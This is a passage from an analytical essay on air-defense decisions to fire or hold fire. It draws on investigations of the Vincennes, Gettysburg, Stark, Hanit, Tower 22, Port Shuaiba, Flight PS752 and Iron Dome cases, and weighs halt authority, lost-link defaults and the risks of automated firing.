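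The investigation's timeline includes no message from Sides telling Vincennes that the aircraft might be an airliner. About three minutes before Rogers fired, a senior officer had put Sides under Rogers's tactical control. The crew of Sides could have told Rogers about their doubts, but they couldn't order him to stop.

One officer aboard Vincennes told Rogers that the track was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the track remained labeled as an F-14.

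The first missile launched 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key and flew for 21 seconds. A halt was still possible for part of that time, but the operators were as convinced as before that the plane was an F-14. Afterward, the crew still reported shooting one down, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

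### Gettysburg fires on two returning jets

The Navy released its 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the times in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time. The shootdown took place late on 21 December 2024 Zulu, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

Strike aircraft from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman set out at about 5 p.m. to attack Houthi targets in Yemen. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the ships lost Link 16, the network that they and the jets use to share positions. The Houthis fired back sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. This surprised Gettysburg's commander, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

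When the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air appeared as "unknown". At 11:25 p.m., the cruiser's crew mistook the first, which was working as a refueling tanker, for a Houthi cruise missile and fired an SM-2 at it. Its two aviators saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. Within about a minute, Gettysburg fired a second SM-2 at another F/A-18 that had just refueled from the tanker. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

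The Navy uses "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, while orders such as "break engage", "hold fire" and "cease fire" tell people to stop. The strike group's staff got the first sign of trouble at 11:25, when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Commanders recognized the danger too late for a Bittersweet call to save the first jet.

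The Gettysburg's crew may have had a chance to protect the second jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the jet's crew saw the first missile explode before they saw another launch. An immediate order to hold fire might have prevented the second launch, though the gap was short. The battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ adds that people did call for a ceasefire, but that others ignored or did not hear them. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from aviators or other watchstanders and the officer in charge did not turn them into an order.

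The second missile almost certainly missed, and there is no sign that anyone stopped it. The pilot lit the afterburners and began evasive maneuvers, and the crew saw the missile's motor burn out. It passed one or two plane lengths behind them, shook the jet and exploded in the water. Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ mentions an abort, and an abort is hard to reconcile with a watch team that gave no order for almost five minutes, although a missile that had lost its guidance on command might have looked similar from the cockpit.

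Investigators found failures in equipment and in training:

- Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks, and Gettysburg lost it repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown.
- The ship's identification equipment showed outdated replies and sometimes failed to display the military's Mode 5 code. The people on duty did not know that it was failing, and nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command.
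- Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.
- The cruiser commanded air defense for the strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. It took no part in planning the strike on Yemen.
- The carrier's air defense briefing did not reach every unit, and the strike group's air defense commander had not fully approved it.
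- Members of the crew did not follow procedures. Nobody challenged the captain firmly enough, which the Navy calls a lack of "forceful backup".

Link 16 and the identification equipment should have been two separate ways to recognize a returning jet, but both were unreliable, and the watch believed both were working. A crew that doesn't know its equipment is losing friendly replies has little reason to halt when one is missing. Navy officials told TWZ that other ships had the same identification fault and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

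### Was time the problem, or authority?

Both captains had the authority to hold fire, which suggests that the easy halt failed because they lacked time and an accurate shared picture of the situation. The investigators' findings support this for Vincennes, with some qualification. Fogarty stressed that Rogers, in the middle of a gunfight, had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire. Crist put the real time for the decision at under a minute.

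But the altitude could be checked at a glance, and Crist blamed the adviser for not checking it. He also blamed Rogers's reorganization of the crew. Rogers had given his most trusted air defense officer a new role as adviser, and a less experienced officer took over the console that should have provided a second check. During the engagement that officer repeatedly pressed buttons out of sequence, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon.

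Lack of time explains less of the Gettysburg shootdown than of the Vincennes one. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to Hodges, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They said action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Hodges had lost track of what was happening, and his team could not help him work it out. Officials accepted that the crews were under great pressure but still called the shootdown preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). In its summary, included in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blames poor joint training, weak backup and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention lack of time.

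Investigators judged the two captains very differently. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently and that no one was negligent, while the Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. The circumstances partly justify the difference, since Rogers faced an unknown aircraft from an enemy airfield and Hodges fired at jets returning to their own carrier. But Fogarty worked on the staff of the regional command responsible for the operation, so his verdict deserves some caution. The Gettysburg findings are harsher on the Navy itself, but the public copy conceals the names and punishments of those responsible.

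Those with the authority to stop the shots, including the captains, believed the threat was real, while most of the people best placed to recognize the mistake lacked that authority. In the Vincennes case, the doubts came from an officer who could not release or withhold missiles and from sailors on another ship. In the Red Sea, the aviators under fire knew Gettysburg was wrong, but they could only radio people who had to believe them and then act.

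Letting more people stop a single engagement could have helped the second F/A-18, if the call had reached the console in time. It would probably have helped the airliner less, because the officer who spoke up said only that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. He might not have stopped the shot, even with the power to do so, while colleagues were shouting that an F-14 was diving at the ship.

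A general halt would have been dangerous in the Red Sea. That night, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones amid reports of more drones in the air. A halt limited to the mistaken tracks would have left the rest of the defense running. Requiring a more senior officer to approve that limited halt would have added another step to a response that already took almost five minutes.

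## USS Stark, INS Hanit and Tower 22: defenses that did not fire

The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg fired when they should have waited. Other crews have wrongly left a weapon idle while an enemy missile or drone reached them. These losses are the best evidence for making defenses harder to halt, but some of them did not involve a halt.

A defense can fail to fire for four reasons:

- An ordered halt: someone tells the crew to stop, or switches the weapon off.
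- A cautious default: the crew or its commanders routinely keep the weapon in a setting in which it cannot fire by itself.
- An identification error: people see the threat and take it for something harmless.
- A failure to detect: neither sensors nor people notice the threat in time.

A false halt requires either an order to halt or a cautious default. The default counts because it stops the weapon just as an order would, even though nobody has decided against firing at the particular missile that arrives. Stricter rules about who may stop a weapon cannot help a crew that mistakes the threat for a bird or sees nothing on its screen.

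The table sorts four attacks by these causes. Port Shuaiba is included for contrast because Army investigators found that no sensor detected the drone.

| Attack | Deaths | Ordered halt | Cautious default | Identification error | Failure to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, Persian Gulf, 1987 | 37 | None reported | Close-in gun on standby | Crew expected an Iraqi jet to fly past | Crew spotted the missiles by eye, too late to respond |
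| INS Hanit, off Lebanon, 2006 | 4 | One disputed report | Missile defense off, partly to protect friendly aircraft | None reported | Missile-tracking equipment on standby |
| Tower 22, Jordan, 2024 | 3 | None reported | None reported | Crew dismissed what the radar showed | Possible |
| Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, 2026 | 6 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes |

### USS Stark: a gun on standby

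In 1987, during its war with Iran, Iraq was attacking ships in the Persian Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi jets had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi Mirage pilot fired two sea-skimming Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian vessel.

The ship's last line of defense was a Phalanx gun, which was on standby throughout the attack, according to the copy of its formal investigation that the U.S. Navy (2018) released. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that the gun was kept out of automatic mode because in that mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

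Keeping the gun out of automatic was a cautious default, if Brindel's account of his reason is right. He was not a reliable witness to the attack itself. He said that he was in the command center and that the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile struck, but investigators placed him in his cabin and the gun on standby. The Navy blanked out the investigators' opinions, including any they had about his reason. Industry sources doubted his reason, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket. Such a filter would have restricted the gun less than keeping it out of automatic, but it would have been imperfect because an Exocet flies at about 600 miles per hour and a fighter can match that.

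A setting that waits for a person does little harm if the person has time to change it. The Stark's crew had several minutes. An American radar plane had been reporting the Mirage for about an hour, and at 8:15 p.m. Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, to keep a close eye on it. The final minutes went as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:03 | The jet is 43 nautical miles away. A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief replies, "No, wait" |
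| 9:05 | The jet turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles, and nobody in the combat information center notices |
| 9:07 | The jet fires its first missile. Moncrief notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | The jet fires again. The ship sends its first two radio warnings |
| 9:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

"No, wait" delayed a radio warning from the Stark. It did not halt a weapon, because nobody had proposed to shoot. An earlier warning might not have worked, since the pilot claimed not to have heard the ones the ship did send, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

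Much of the delay occurred because the crew was not ready to use the ship's defenses. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at about 8:50, with a colleague's permission but without telling Moncrief, and was still away when the missiles hit. The officer whom Moncrief sent to the weapons console found the ship's second-in-command sitting at it and had to ask him to move. Brindel believed that the ship was at readiness condition yellow, while Moncrief and others on watch thought it was at white. The Naval Institute says this is why the weapons officer had not prepared his console. It also reports that an operator had turned off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily. A lookout's report of an incoming missile reached the bridge but not Moncrief.

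The rules of engagement did not forbid any of the steps that would have made the ship ready. They gave a commander the right and the responsibility to protect his unit, and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Brindel pointed out that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly and that he could fire on them only if they showed hostile intent. The Naval Institute thinks that fear of shooting down an Iraqi jet by mistake may have made American crews generally more restrained.

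Three days earlier, however, another Iraqi Mirage had approached USS Coontz in the same waters. The ship asked the aircraft by radio to identify itself, turned broadside, put a missile on its launcher and armed its chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar-guided missiles. The pilot never turned toward Coontz, so the episode does not show that these steps would have defeated an attack, but it suggests that a crew could prepare its weapons under the existing rules without firing at anyone.

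Moncrief's watch made an unusual identification error. They knew the aircraft was an Iraqi fighter that could carry Exocets, but they misjudged what its pilot would do. They expected the plane to pass no closer than 11 miles and began collecting data for a routine report. If they had understood the danger, they could have changed the gun's setting.

The gun might not have saved the ship even then. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But the missiles arrived near the edge of the gun's field of fire, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. The gun had also intermittently failed a test before the voyage, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. Unnamed officials cited in the Los Angeles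 Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said there was no evidence that the Phalanx could not have fired, but they were troubled that it raised no alarm, which it should have done even in manual mode. The 37 deaths are therefore an upper limit on the deaths the default caused.

The Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief and let them leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The Navy also modified its rules of engagement. A year later, Admiral Crowe listed the attack on the Stark among the incidents that formed the context of the Vincennes shootdown, in an endorsement that the U.S. Department of Defense published with the investigation. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes knew that the Stark had waited and been hit.

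### INS Hanit: turning off a missile defense among friendly aircraft

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with the armed group Hezbollah, a C-802 anti-ship missile hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off the coast of Lebanon and killed four sailors. The ship carried the Barak missile defense system, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jamming equipment, but none of them engaged the missile.

The Israeli navy gave its first explanation the next day. Greenberg reports in *Inquiry* that the ship could intercept incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but the navy had not activated that system because many Israeli planes were flying in the area. Navy sources added that they would have turned it on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles. The danger to friendly aircraft justified leaving the system off only because the danger from enemy missiles seemed negligible.

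The second estimate was wrong. Kessner (2006), in *Committee*, reports that an official committee led by Nir Maor, a reserve admiral, found no specific intelligence about Hezbollah's weapons. It did find older information from which the navy could have assumed that the group might have coastal missiles. The committee mainly criticized the navy's understanding of the war, and better intelligence would have been a more direct remedy than a rule against switching defenses off.

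A source told Kessner it was understandable that the Hanit's captain did not keep the systems on full automatic, citing the presence of Israeli aircraft, an enemy not known to have anti-ship missiles, and the strain of long patrols on a crew of about 55 with few experienced officers. Automatic mode is supposed to relieve a tired crew, but when many friendly planes are nearby, a captain will want alert people watching the system, so fatigue becomes another reason to leave it off.

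The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* gives a different account, quoting a Defense News report that an electronic warfare officer switched active defenses to standby "without informing the ship's commander". If that happened, Hanit is a case of an ordered but badly controlled halt. Requiring the captain's approval might have prevented it, and so might a simple display showing him that the defenses were off.

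Both accounts could be true, since a navy that saw no missile threat might well have tolerated an officer who put the equipment on standby. UPI's *Israel Probes Naval Missile Defense Failure* (2006) reports that an earlier navy inquiry recommended no penalties for the ship's senior officers, which is consistent with either account.

*Full details of the Hezbullah INS Hanit kill* (Herc the Merc, 2007), a post on a military discussion forum, reproduces part of a Defense News article on the Maor inquiry. According to the article, someone had deactivated Barak before the attack, while Phalanx, the decoys and the electronic warfare suite were working but on standby. A radar fault had reduced the ship's detection range, but the radar could still have detected the missile if the crew had operated it properly. Most of the crew were at Sabbath dinner. A forum copy is a weak source, but its account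 of the equipment agrees with Kessner's sources.

Those sources claimed that any one of the ship's four layers of defense could have stopped the missile if it had been on and working. Some of the sources were from the defense industry, which was selling Barak abroad and had an interest in blaming the crew. But investigators found no technical fault that would have mattered, so the case that a halt led to deaths is stronger for the Hanit than for the Stark, where the gun itself may not have worked.

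### Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba: no halt to lift

Tower 22 is a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. A drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit its living quarters on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

The first explanation of the Tower 22 attack closely resembled the Hanit case. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted officials who said an American drone was returning to base at the same time, so nobody tried to shoot the attacker down. About a week later, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reported a different initial assessment. The drone had probably flown too low for American forces to detect, and the base had no weapon that could shoot it down.

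The Army's full investigation does not fully support either version. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), which carried the Washington Post's account of the report, an unknown object appeared on the radar at about 5:31 a.m., approaching from the south. The watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed. Team members later told investigators that they had seen two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or told people to take cover, and the attacking drone struck four minutes after the object appeared.

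The American drone distracted the crew, and the militia may have chosen that moment because of it. There is no finding that the crew confused the two drones and held fire to protect their own. The public account is incomplete because the Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report and blacked out much of the rest.

The base had no system that could shoot drones down, only electronic ones that could disable them or push them off course. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the regional headquarters, had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployments. It had also refused a better radar. An airman who had served at the base told The Intercept (2024) that one radar was "broken 80 percent of the time". Army Central withheld a defense in that sense, but it was allocating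 scarce equipment, not halting a weapon already in place. When another drone approached some time after the attack, an air defense system at an American garrison 13 miles away shot it down.

Authority did play a part at Tower 22, but it was the authority to order people to take cover, which the crew failed to do. An enlisted soldier was in charge of the night watch, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". There is a strong case for letting the most junior person on duty raise the alarm, because a missed attack can kill people and a false alarm only disturbs their sleep. The Army disciplined four officers, put more leaders on the base and shortened the night shift from 12 hours to eight.

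At Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, the crew had even less information to act on. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post there and killed six soldiers. The Army reported that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone and that no alarm sounded, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. A person familiar with the findings said that a jet-powered Shahed drone dived vertically onto the building, according to Anews. Automatic mode would have made no difference, because the computer had no track to engage.

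The order to stand down that morning applied to people, not to air defenses. Soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. when a loudspeaker announced the "all clear" at about 9:38, and the drone hit some 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Under US doctrine, lowering an air defense warning takes more authority than raising one, and the same reasoning applies to an "all clear". But holding the soldiers in bunkers longer would have helped only if someone had a reason to expect another drone.

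The Army's explanation is convenient for it, since nobody can blame commanders for missing an undetectable weapon. Briefers told the families that the drone used "new, advanced technology", but Outlook India's *Iranian Drone Attack On US Troops In Kuwait* notes that Russia had used similar drones in Ukraine. The Army found several drone defenses in place at the port. But according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, a wounded officer who filed a whistleblower complaint, told reporters that the operations center had nothing designed to protect it from an air attack, and his unit had requested more protection the week before. The dispute is about sensors and equipment, and neither side alleges that anyone ordered a working defense to stop.

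### Why failures to fire are counted less often

A wrongful engagement leaves a launch record and a wreck, and the armed forces have to explain why they killed their own people or civilians. When a defense fails to fire, the deaths are recorded as losses to an enemy attack. The Stark investigators recommended a claim against Iraq for the damage and the deaths. The claim was fair, but a list of Iraqi attacks would not show that the ship's gun was on standby.

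Many false halts also leave no casualties. Hezbollah fired three missiles on the night it hit Hanit, according to the reposted Defense News article. One overshot and sank a merchant ship some 60 kilometers away, and another apparently exploded on launch. If the third had missed, four fewer people would have died and there would probably have been no public inquiry into why the ship's defenses were off. Armed forces also have good reason to keep such findings secret, because an enemy could learn from them when and where a defense is weak.

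Counting only shootdowns of friendly aircraft makes halts look safer than they are. An analyst who did so would find many deaths from firing and almost none from holding back, and would conclude that halts should be as easy as possible.

The opposite mistake is to blame a halt for every attack that gets through. Fifty people died in the four attacks described here, but nine of them, at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba, died where no halt was involved. At most, halts account for the other 41 deaths, and 37 of those count only if the Stark's gun would have worked. Only deaths that a halt caused could be weighed against wrongful engagements.

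Cases where a halt prevented a mistake also go uncounted, because nobody reports a friendly plane that flew past a gun in manual mode. Patriot's error rate in Iraq could be calculated because every engagement is logged, but there is no such log for cautious defaults. The nearest thing is the record of the Iraqi air campaign before the Stark attack, when Iraqi jets flew over American warships every day and the crews held their fire. That was the right decision every time until 17 May 1987.

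## Flight PS752: a missile crew that could not reach its commanders

The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg could talk to their superiors while they decided whether to fire. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile operator near Tehran reportedly tried to reach his commanders and got no answer. He launched two missiles without permission at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport. All 176 people aboard died.

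Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, part of the country's civil aviation authority, published its final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) followed in June. A team of Canadian officials had checked Iran's claims against public evidence and classified intelligence, which outsiders can't verify. Neither side was neutral. The Iranian board declared the military's conduct outside its scope, although the military had fired the missiles, and Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking compensation. Still, both concluded that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and the Canadians found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

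### Twenty seconds without an answer

At about 2 a.m. that day, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting the United States to strike back, it positioned mobile air defenses around Tehran. One was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometers away. It belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects Iran's political system.

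The crew of an SA-15 has to align it with north so that directions on the screen match directions on the ground. This unit was misaligned by 105 degrees, so an aircraft climbing out of the airport, which was southeast of the unit, would have seemed to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

Flight 752 took off at 6:12 a.m. Iranian investigators say the operator reported a target to his Coordination Center at 6:14:19, but the message never arrived and does not appear in the center's recordings. He heard nothing back and fired twenty seconds after his report. The missile exploded near the aircraft 17 seconds later. He fired again 13 seconds after that, and the plane crashed at 6:18.

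General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had "10 seconds to decide". The investigators' times suggest the operator had longer. According to the Canadian timeline, he misidentified the plane at 6:13:56, which would be 43 seconds before launch, but that entry draws on the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), an interim report whose times may not match those in the final one. Hajizadeh may have meant the time left after the operator gave up on the link. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour would cross the SA-15's range in about a minute, so the operator had little time by any of these figures.

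The alignment error explains only why the target's direction appeared wrong. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the error should not have affected the target's apparent speed or climb. The team writes that a competent operator of an SA-15 in good condition should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but that the system can't easily make that distinction by itself. Both can be true only if competent use includes checking with a headquarters that knows the civilian traffic.

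The crew may have had other ways to check what the plane was. Some SA-15s carry identification equipment, but Russian sets can use a different radio band from airliners' transponders. A camera might have shown the plane's flashing lights in the dark. Some countries with older systems mark civilian air lanes on the radar screen by hand. Iran has not disclosed which of these the crew had or used. The Canadians had unconfirmed information that the operator trained others on the SA-15, so inexperience may not explain the shootdown.

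The SA-15 steers its missiles by radio command, and the experts thought the operator could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off guidance at any point in the 17 seconds between launch and intercept. But he believed he was shooting at a cruise missile, and if the link to his commanders was down, nobody outside the vehicle could tell him otherwise.

### Where Iran and Canada disagree

The Iranian board's finding on the cause begins with the launch of two missiles and the detonation of the first near the aircraft, as quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure*. Canada does not dispute this. The disagreements are about how the crew came to launch the missiles.

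| Question | Iran's account | Canadian team's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How did the alignment error arise? | The crew made it when they moved the vehicle 100 meters at 4:54 a.m. | The error is likely, but so short a move would not normally cause it |
| Was the radar on for earlier flights? | No, the unit was on standby until 6:07 | Probably yes, since standby makes little sense on the highest alert |
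| Did the operator ask for approval? | Yes, but the message did not get through | The team could not confirm that he tried |
| Why did the link fail? | Hajizadeh suggested a clogged network or jamming | Overload is more likely, and there is no evidence of jamming |
| Did he have authority to fire? | No | Nothing contradicts Iran's account |
| Who was at fault? | The operator, through a chain of errors | The operator, his immediate commanders and senior officials |

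The dispute over whether the radar was on standby matters most for whether the crew could have been halted. Four airliners left the airport on similar paths between 4:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the radar was on, each probably appeared to come from the wrong direction, which would have given the operator reason to ask his commanders about them. The Canadians conclude that those commanders very likely missed several chances to spot the error and stand the crew down. Doing so would not have required a split-second decision, and it would have idled one vehicle out of Iran's reported fleet of 29.

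If Iran is right that the unit was on standby, Flight 752 was the first departure the crew saw after the move. The Canadian version seems more plausible to me, because a unit expecting an American strike had little reason to switch off its radar for more than an hour. But the team infers the earlier exchanges from Iran's stated procedures and publishes no record of them.

The cause of the communications failure is also uncertain. The Canadians say the network may have been overloaded, or the commander's staff may have been too busy to process messages as they came in. The missing recording suggests a network problem. However, an overloaded network should have affected other crews too, and Iran has not said that it did.

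### The decision to keep flying

Before the attack on the bases, Iran's military had assessed the risk that its own defenses would misidentify an airliner. It rated the risk very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, high on four air routes in the west, and low for departures from Tehran. Controllers stopped using the four western routes at about 5:15 a.m. They left the airspace over Tehran open, although the military had put missile units on high alert beside the airport.

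The one precaution that applied to Flight 752 required the military to approve each departure. At 5:51 the pilots asked to start their engines, controllers passed the request to a joint civil-military center, and the clearance came back by 5:55. Some part of the Iranian military therefore knew that the airliner was about to leave. Iran says the center also had civilian radar data, but the Canadians could not establish whether anyone sent this information to the missile crew or its commanders.

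The failed call therefore matters more than the consultations in the earlier shootdowns. The American commander in Bahrain who approved the Vincennes shot was relying on what Vincennes had told him. The Iranian operator's superiors may have had independent information that the target was an airliner, so if the call had gone through, there was a good chance they would have refused approval on the basis of that information.

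The Canadian team called Iran's risk assessment "severely flawed" and argued that the government should have closed the airspace or at least warned airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration had barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace at 3:40 a.m. because of possible "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on the agency's distribution list. Iran issued notices only after the crash, and these covered the border and the western routes. By the time Flight 752 took off, 21 flights had landed at the airport that morning and nine had departed. Closing the airspace would have protected passengers without taking any missile battery out of service.

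### Whether to hold or fire

A crew that hears nothing from its commanders needs a default rule, which either forbids it to fire (a hold default) or lets it fire on its own judgment (a fire default).

By Iran's account, a crew that could not reach its commanders had to hold fire. Canadian investigators think Iran had probably delegated authority to fire further down than usual that night, but they consider it very unlikely that the operator himself had it. The operator broke the rule, and nothing in the launcher stopped him. An electronic lock that only the Coordination Center could open would have saved Flight 752, but it would also have prevented the crew from firing at a real cruise missile while the link was down.

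The hold default can therefore cause a false halt that nobody orders, even when the crew has identified the target correctly. The fire default, however, gives the crew more freedom to shoot just as the crew loses its best source of information about friendly and civilian aircraft.

The default that kills fewer people depends on how many people each mistake would kill and how likely the target is to be hostile. Suppose a wrong shot would kill the 176 people on an airliner, a real missile would kill ten people on the ground, and the interceptor is equally likely to hit either. Firing saves lives on average only if the chance that the target is hostile exceeds 176/(176 + 10), or about 95 percent. If the missile would kill 1,000 people, the threshold falls to about 15 percent.

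The threshold for firing also depends on who else is flying. With civilian traffic grounded, the worst likely mistake might be shooting down a two-person military jet. If the suspected missile would kill ten people, the threshold then drops from 95 percent to about 17 percent. A fire default is therefore much easier to justify in closed airspace. Iran kept its airspace open, which suited a hold default, but relied on one frightened man to follow it.

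A lost link can be evidence of an attack, since enemies try to cut communications. Suppose a track has a 1 percent chance of being hostile before the link fails, and links fail ten times as often during attacks as at other times. The failure then raises the chance to about 9 percent, which is still far too low to justify shooting at a possible airliner. The increase would be smaller on a night like 8 January, when the defenders' own alert could clog the network without any attack.

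Commanders could set different defaults for different targets. They could tell an isolated crew to hold fire against anything whose speed and height fit an airliner, but let it fire at tracks that no airliner could produce. They could also forbid independent fire near an airport while allowing it elsewhere. Such rules depend on the accuracy of the crew's data. A rule based on direction would have failed on 8 January, while one based on climb might have worked. The isolated Patriot battery that held fire in 2003 shows that a crew may also hold fire when its default is to shoot.

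### When the enemy cuts the link

If a missile crew loses contact with its commanders, a weapon that needs their permission can't fire, but they also can't halt one that fires until told to stop. The Pentagon has favored having unmanned platforms hold fire when they lose contact, but an air defense unit that does the same leaves the people it protects exposed.

An enemy who knows what a crew does by default when it loses contact with its commanders can exploit it. If the default is to hold fire, the enemy can disable the battery by jamming its radio. If the default is to fire, jamming prevents commanders from stopping mistakes, and the enemy can then send decoys for the crew to waste missiles on, or wait for the crew to hit a friendly aircraft. After such a mistake, the defender loses more than the aircraft, because pilots and airlines stop flying there.

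An enemy may be able to cut a missile crew off from its commanders without jamming. A saturation attack produces more reports and requests than a headquarters can answer, and a credible threat of attack may do the same. If the Canadian team is right about overload, Iran's own preparations broke the crew's link to its commanders. No American strike came that night, although Hajizadeh said the air defense network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire".

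A backup channel is the obvious remedy, and the Canadians criticized Iran for not explaining whether it had one. A backup helps only if it fails independently of the main channel, so a second radio doesn't help if both radios lead to the same overworked officer.

Halts built into the weapon work even when the crew cannot reach its commanders. A computer can block firing at aircraft inside a marked air lane, although in the case of Flight 752 the alignment error would have put the lane in the wrong place. Permission to fire can also expire after a set time unless headquarters renews it, but an enemy who can keep the link down can then wait for the permission to run out.

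### What would change if a computer had fired

A human operator shot down Flight 752 using an SA-15, whose software helped to detect and display the target. The available evidence is that the operator identified the aircraft as hostile and chose to launch both missiles. The case therefore can't show how an automatic system would behave, though some of the failures in this case would also affect one.

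A computer would have used the same faulty alignment. If its criteria for a hostile missile had included the direction of approach, the error would have counted against the airliner, as it did for the operator. The computer would also have needed a default action for lost communications, which someone would have had to choose long before anyone knew which aircraft would be overhead.

The operator's fear and disobedience would not carry over to an automated system. If correctly programmed to hold fire by default, the system would have done so however threatening the target looked. It could also have compared speed and altitude in a fraction of a second and spent the remaining time trying another channel.

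But a system set to fire by default, using bad criteria, would have fired at every aircraft that matched them. The misaligned radar may have been running while four other airliners took off, and the crew fired at none of them. An automatic system might have fired at all four. Unlike a human crew, whose mistakes vary from one target to the next, a computer can repeat the same mistake until somebody halts it. Without a communications link, only somebody at the site can do that.

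## Iron Dome: stopping interceptors within seconds over cities

Israeli crews using Iron Dome to defend towns beside the Gaza Strip may have five seconds to decide, compared with at least twenty for the operator who shot down Flight 752. Israel has used the system since March 2011 against short-range rockets and artillery shells. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says it has intercepted thousands of targets, so its crews have had many chances to make mistakes and sometimes to correct them.

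### How a battery chooses its targets

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control center, and three or four launchers with 20 interceptors each. According to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*, the radar and control center detect a projectile within seconds of its launch, then calculate its trajectory and target. An unguided rocket follows a curve that depends mainly on its speed and angle when its motor burns out. Once the radar has tracked the first part of the curve, the computer can estimate where the rocket will land.

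If the predicted impact point is open ground, the battery can let the rocket fall. Interceptors cost about $50,000 each, and a full battery holds only 60 to 80. Elisha, an Iron Dome operator, told Israel Today that crews who waste ammunition on stray rockets will not be ready for the ones heading for towns.

Letting a rocket fall has the same physical effect as halting fire at it, but it endangers almost nobody if the system has correctly predicted where the rocket will land. If the prediction is wrong and the rocket hits a house, the result is as bad as a false halt, even though nobody ordered one.

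Commanders can change how much risk they accept. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses in 2018, said that in quiet periods he would intercept threats he would let pass in an emergency, as Zitun reports in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*.

### What the crew decides

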